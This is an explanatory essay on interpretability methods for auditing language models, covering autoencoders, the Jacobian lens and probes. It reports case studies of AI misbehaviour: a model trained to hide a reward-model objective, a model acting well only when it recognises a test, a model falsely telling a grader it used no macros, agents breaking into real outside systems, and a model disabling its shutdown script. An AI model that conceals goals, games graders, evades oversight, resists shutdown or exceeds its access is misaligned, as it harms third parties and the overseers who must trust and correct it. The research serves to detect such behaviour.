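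Tests on artificial data give even clearer results, because researchers choose every feature. When Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from a known set of features, autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, the hidden features included circles, spheres and other curved shapes. A standard autoencoder reproduced about 53 per cent of the variation in each one, while autoencoders that group several directions together reproduced 93 to 97 per cent. The data matched the grouped method's assumptions, so this is a fair test of whether the method works under those assumptions, but it can't show that real networks meet them.

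In a new kind of test, a language model reads another network's weights and has to say what that network was trained to do. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) used a prompt containing an image classifier with 124,098 trained parameters and six possible outputs. The language model had to describe the training images, quote the weights it relied on, and report low confidence if the weights didn't support a specific answer. The researchers can mark the answer because they know the dataset, but they can't infer from a correct answer that the language model understands the classifier's function. The weights nearest the input might reveal that the images were satellite photographs without revealing how the classifier tells a road from a river.

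### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Did the researchers state their prediction before seeing the result? Cammarata's labels for faint curves looked wrong only after the neuron had responded to them.
2. Would a rival explanation predict something different? Photographs of clocks fit both a curve detector and a clock detector, and only drawn curves separated them.
3. Do the tests cover weak activations as well as strong ones? Clear and imperfect curves supplied only 55 per cent of one curve detector's output.
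4. Did the intervention keep activations within their normal range, and did the researchers patch neurons separately as well as in combination? A direction can change an answer through a neuron that is normally inactive.
5. If removing a unit had little effect, did anyone look for backups? GPT-2 Small lost about 5 per cent of its preference for the right name when three important heads were missing.
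6. Did the researchers confirm gradient estimates by actually changing the activations? Attribution patching can report almost no effect where attention would shift by half.
7. Is the control a demanding one? Random features are easy to beat if most of them are barely active.
8. Does the score hold up input by input, and does the altered model beat a constant guess? Opposite errors can cancel, and a recovery of 72 per cent can accompany a loss worse than a constant guess would give.
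9. Does the method give a worse result on a network with random weights? Scores for autoencoder features often don't.
10. Has the method found planted answers of the same kind? With the best visualisation tool in the 2023 study, people still missed about half of them.

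## What inspections of recent models have found

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the two stages of training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first stage trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, a team had to work out that the model's odd habits all came from doing whatever it believed reward models would reward.

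Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. A fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. Because they had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

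A later experiment suggests that the autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on data that didn't. In this case, the passages that researchers read to label a feature could be the incriminating documents themselves, so the autoencoder may have served mainly to search the training data for them.

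### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, explains that this result was not reassuring because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

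Researchers at Anthropic responded by steering the model away from this recognition. The method needs two matched prompts, only one of which mentions a test. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction v, which the researchers then remove from the model's activations h while it works:

v = h(prompt that mentions a test) − h(matched prompt)

h ← h − αv

The researchers did not rely on feature visualisation or attribution, because they already knew which property they wanted and built a direction for it. Suppressing that direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, which behavioural tests alone had missed. According to the DeepMind team, features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

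The 8 per cent does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Subtracting v could also weaken something else that differs between the two prompts, such as general caution. Only a comparison with subtracting random directions of the same length can show how much of the rise is specific to test recognition.

### Turning activations into paragraphs

Steering works when researchers know what to look for, but in an audit they often have only a strange transcript and no precise question. Anthropic's team developed natural language autoencoders for this situation. These compress an activation into a paragraph of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features to interpret.

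The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

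1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

If the average error is 0.15 and the average distance is 0.5, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, so the systems started with scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Without this initial training, the verbaliser sometimes learned to write garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode.

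A paragraph describing one activation on one token is closer to feature visualisation than to attribution, because it describes what the network represents. But a visualisation describes a unit's behaviour across many inputs. The paragraph also doesn't give contributions, as attribution would. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

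Researchers can test a description by editing it. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two outputs. At a high enough strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions have an imperfect causal connection to what the model writes.

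### What the paragraphs revealed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five transcripts in five languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

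The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is the most convincing published case because inspecting the model's internals led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model.

In a second case, the researchers used feature labels and attribution as the check. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

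They then computed an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem and contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the calculator's result. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, and its agreement with the other method adds some support because the two methods fail in different ways. The graph is much weaker evidence that the model did not intend to mislead, because such an intention has no equally obvious feature to look for.

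The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten reasoning about graders, produced a more worrying example. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. In the descriptions of the model's internal activity, the line was a way to mislead the grader. A careful reviewer could have caught the false declaration by reading the script, but the descriptions added a possible motive.

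The researchers tested whether such descriptions can be right in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with system instructions that revealed a small reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting difference vector at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit contained no reference to odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something in the model's representation of the reward.

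### False details and hidden suspicions

The descriptions often contain false statements. When a passage was about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

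All of these checks concern the model's input text, which anyone can read, so they can't establish how often a description is wrong about the model's suspicions or intentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this indirectly by changing how likely Opus 4.6 was to think it was being tested and checking whether the descriptions changed too.

The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test in writing. Steering the model towards awareness raised the share on all six evaluations where they tried it, and steering it away lowered the share. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the share stayed the same or fell, although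 several of the differences were within noise.

This is good evidence that the measure moves in the right direction. The percentages themselves mean much less. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a transcript with 50 of them would have a chance of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

so the result depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Their estimate of the background rate was 4 per cent, from two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both of those were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could easily be several points higher. The measure can also miss awareness that is plain to see. On a test that tempts the model into blackmail, it found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because few of the sampled tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

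The counts of awareness in later system cards, such as the one for Mythos 5.2, call for similar caution.

### The planted objective again

The team also re-examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. This time an AI agent did the auditing, and neither the sparse autoencoder nor the natural language autoencoder was trained on the invented documents. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from them indirectly.

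Agents with the new tool could find the cause without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the tool's descriptions across the reply, and found one that described this as a known bias of reward models. Features from the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agents in any condition. They identified individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

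Three details limit the result. The verbaliser found the cause when trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when trained on a later layer, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence. Finally, agents that could search only the first-stage training data did well without any internal tool, because they tended to search for "reward model" and find the documents almost immediately.

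A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's question about an activation instead of describing it freely. Rephrasing a question shifted the scores of the team's oracles by about 10 per cent. The oracles also produced confident but made-up explanations. An oracle can guess an answer from the wording of a question such as "Did the model think this was a test?", so an unprompted mention of a test is better evidence.

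### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), published in July, introduced a reader that does use gradients. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in this case of every number in the residual stream's final layer with respect to every number in an earlier one. The researchers average this table over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones:

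J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

score for a word ≈ u · Jh

Here h is the activation being read, and u contains the weights that turn the final layer into that word's logit. (The full calculation also normalises Jh before using u.) Sorting the scores gives a list of words for each layer and token.

The score is a form of activation times gradient, but the gradient is averaged across prompts, which changes what the score measures. Suppose the gradient of the "rugby" logit with respect to some unit is 0.9 on one prompt, 0 on a second and 0.6 on a third, for an average of 0.5. If the unit has an activation of 4 on the second prompt, the lens gives "rugby" a score of 2. Attribution would correctly give zero, because a small change in the unit would have no effect on the "rugby" logit on that prompt. The lens therefore describes what an activation usually promotes, like the descriptions based on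 output words in the first section, better than it explains why the model gave a particular answer.

The older logit lens skips J and applies u directly to h. It gives similar results in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier layers because the network represents things differently there.

Gurnee and colleagues found that usually no more than 25 of the lens's directions are strongly active at once. They call the set of activations that such small combinations can produce the J-space. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model output that answer, and swapping the directions for soccer and rugby changed the answer to "Rugby". They repeated such swaps using different parts of the model's representation of each concept.

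| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Swaps that put the new word in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | – | 88% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part of the concept outside it | about 93% | 5% |

A small part of the representation thus controls most of what the model can report. The researchers acknowledge that their method builds in some relationship of this kind, because they defined the directions by their effects on words. Another experiment is less open to this objection. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones, and neither number appeared in the output.

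In safety audits, the lens can show words about strategy, such as "leverage", that don't appear in the model's reply. In some alignment tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The removals are better evidence because they changed the model's behaviour. In the last two cases, the researchers already knew how the models had been trained, which makes it easier to recognise words as signs of misbehaviour.

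The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Anthropic also reports that Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers prevented it from using the J-space. A harmful habit that is as automatic as these abilities might never appear in the lens. In an early outside check, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model.

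### Investigating real break-ins

In several incidents during 2026, Claude models went beyond simulated targets and affected real organisations. Anthropic had to find and explain these cases, and the published evidence comes mostly from text.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. After discovering a fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan, which did not require access to the models' activations, found the same four incidents and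 no others as severe.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its assigned task impossible, tried eight times to stop, and then attacked a third party's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that only 1 per cent of the model's blocks of written reasoning considered whether the machine might belong to an unrelated organisation. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79 per cent of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and 21 per cent described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise.

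These figures suggest a mistake, perhaps a reckless one, more than a deliberate attack on a stranger. But they depend on the model's own account, not on feature descriptions or attribution, and Haiku's explanation of how it adds shows that such accounts can be wrong even when there is nothing to hide.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and reviewed the other eight.

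Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put substantial work into them. Comparing the nine runs with the other 34 would be a good use of internal methods. If some feature distinguished the two groups before the first unsanctioned action, researchers could suppress it and repeat the runs in a sealed copy of the test to see whether it affected the model's behaviour.

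### When simple probes beat learned features

Google DeepMind's team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make better detectors. In a study it published in March 2025, it compared two ways of recognising harmful requests. An ordinary probe uses every number in an activation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns the total into a probability. The alternative applies the same formula to a few autoencoder features. The team expected this version to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request, because a handful of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

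Instead, the ordinary probe did better, and was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A probe restricted to one feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on requests like those it was trained on, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

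This result is strong evidence against using autoencoder features as detectors when labelled examples exist. It is weaker evidence against using them to explain a network, which probes don't do. It also doesn't test attribution, or the neurons that Cammarata and others have since argued are readable.

### Two laboratories change course

After these results, the DeepMind team made autoencoders a lower priority, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in its approach. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations, and concluded that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. It now prefers to start with a task that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only if those fail. It still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody has thought to look for.

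One of the team's examples needed no internal method. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Building an attribution graph would have taken far more work and might have added nothing.

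Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

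Lindsey's reasons are practical. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to explain these cases now. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. Monitoring activations may be the only way to see some of this unwritten reasoning.

### The case for taking the whole network apart

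The newer methods read activations, so however accurate they become, they can reveal a fault only if someone runs an input that triggers it. In the invoice example, the unit behind the faulty approvals was never active on the smaller test invoices. Neither a natural language autoencoder nor the Jacobian lens would have any activity from that unit to report, and a probe would need examples of the fault before it could learn to detect it. The weights that produce the fault are always present, so a sufficiently complete analysis of them could find it before anyone submitted a large invoice.

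Critics also worry about which research the pragmatic approach rewards. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers must beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubts that anyone could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries, and fears that requiring researchers to show a route to impact in advance will steer them away from such discoveries.

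The DeepMind team accepts some of this. Its members disagree about how much basic research the field needs, but they write that some researchers should continue it and that more ambitious goals might succeed with time. They still consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, and they expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

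For the next year or so, the pragmatic case seems stronger, since developers already have incidents to explain and the simpler tools have helped with real audits. But those tools can't find faults that haven't been triggered, so the argument from untriggered faults is no weaker. A fair test would be to plant a fault in a large model, supply only inputs that never trigger it, and withhold the training data. Researchers reading activations should find nothing. Those analysing the weights would have to show they could distinguish the fault from everything else the network has learned.
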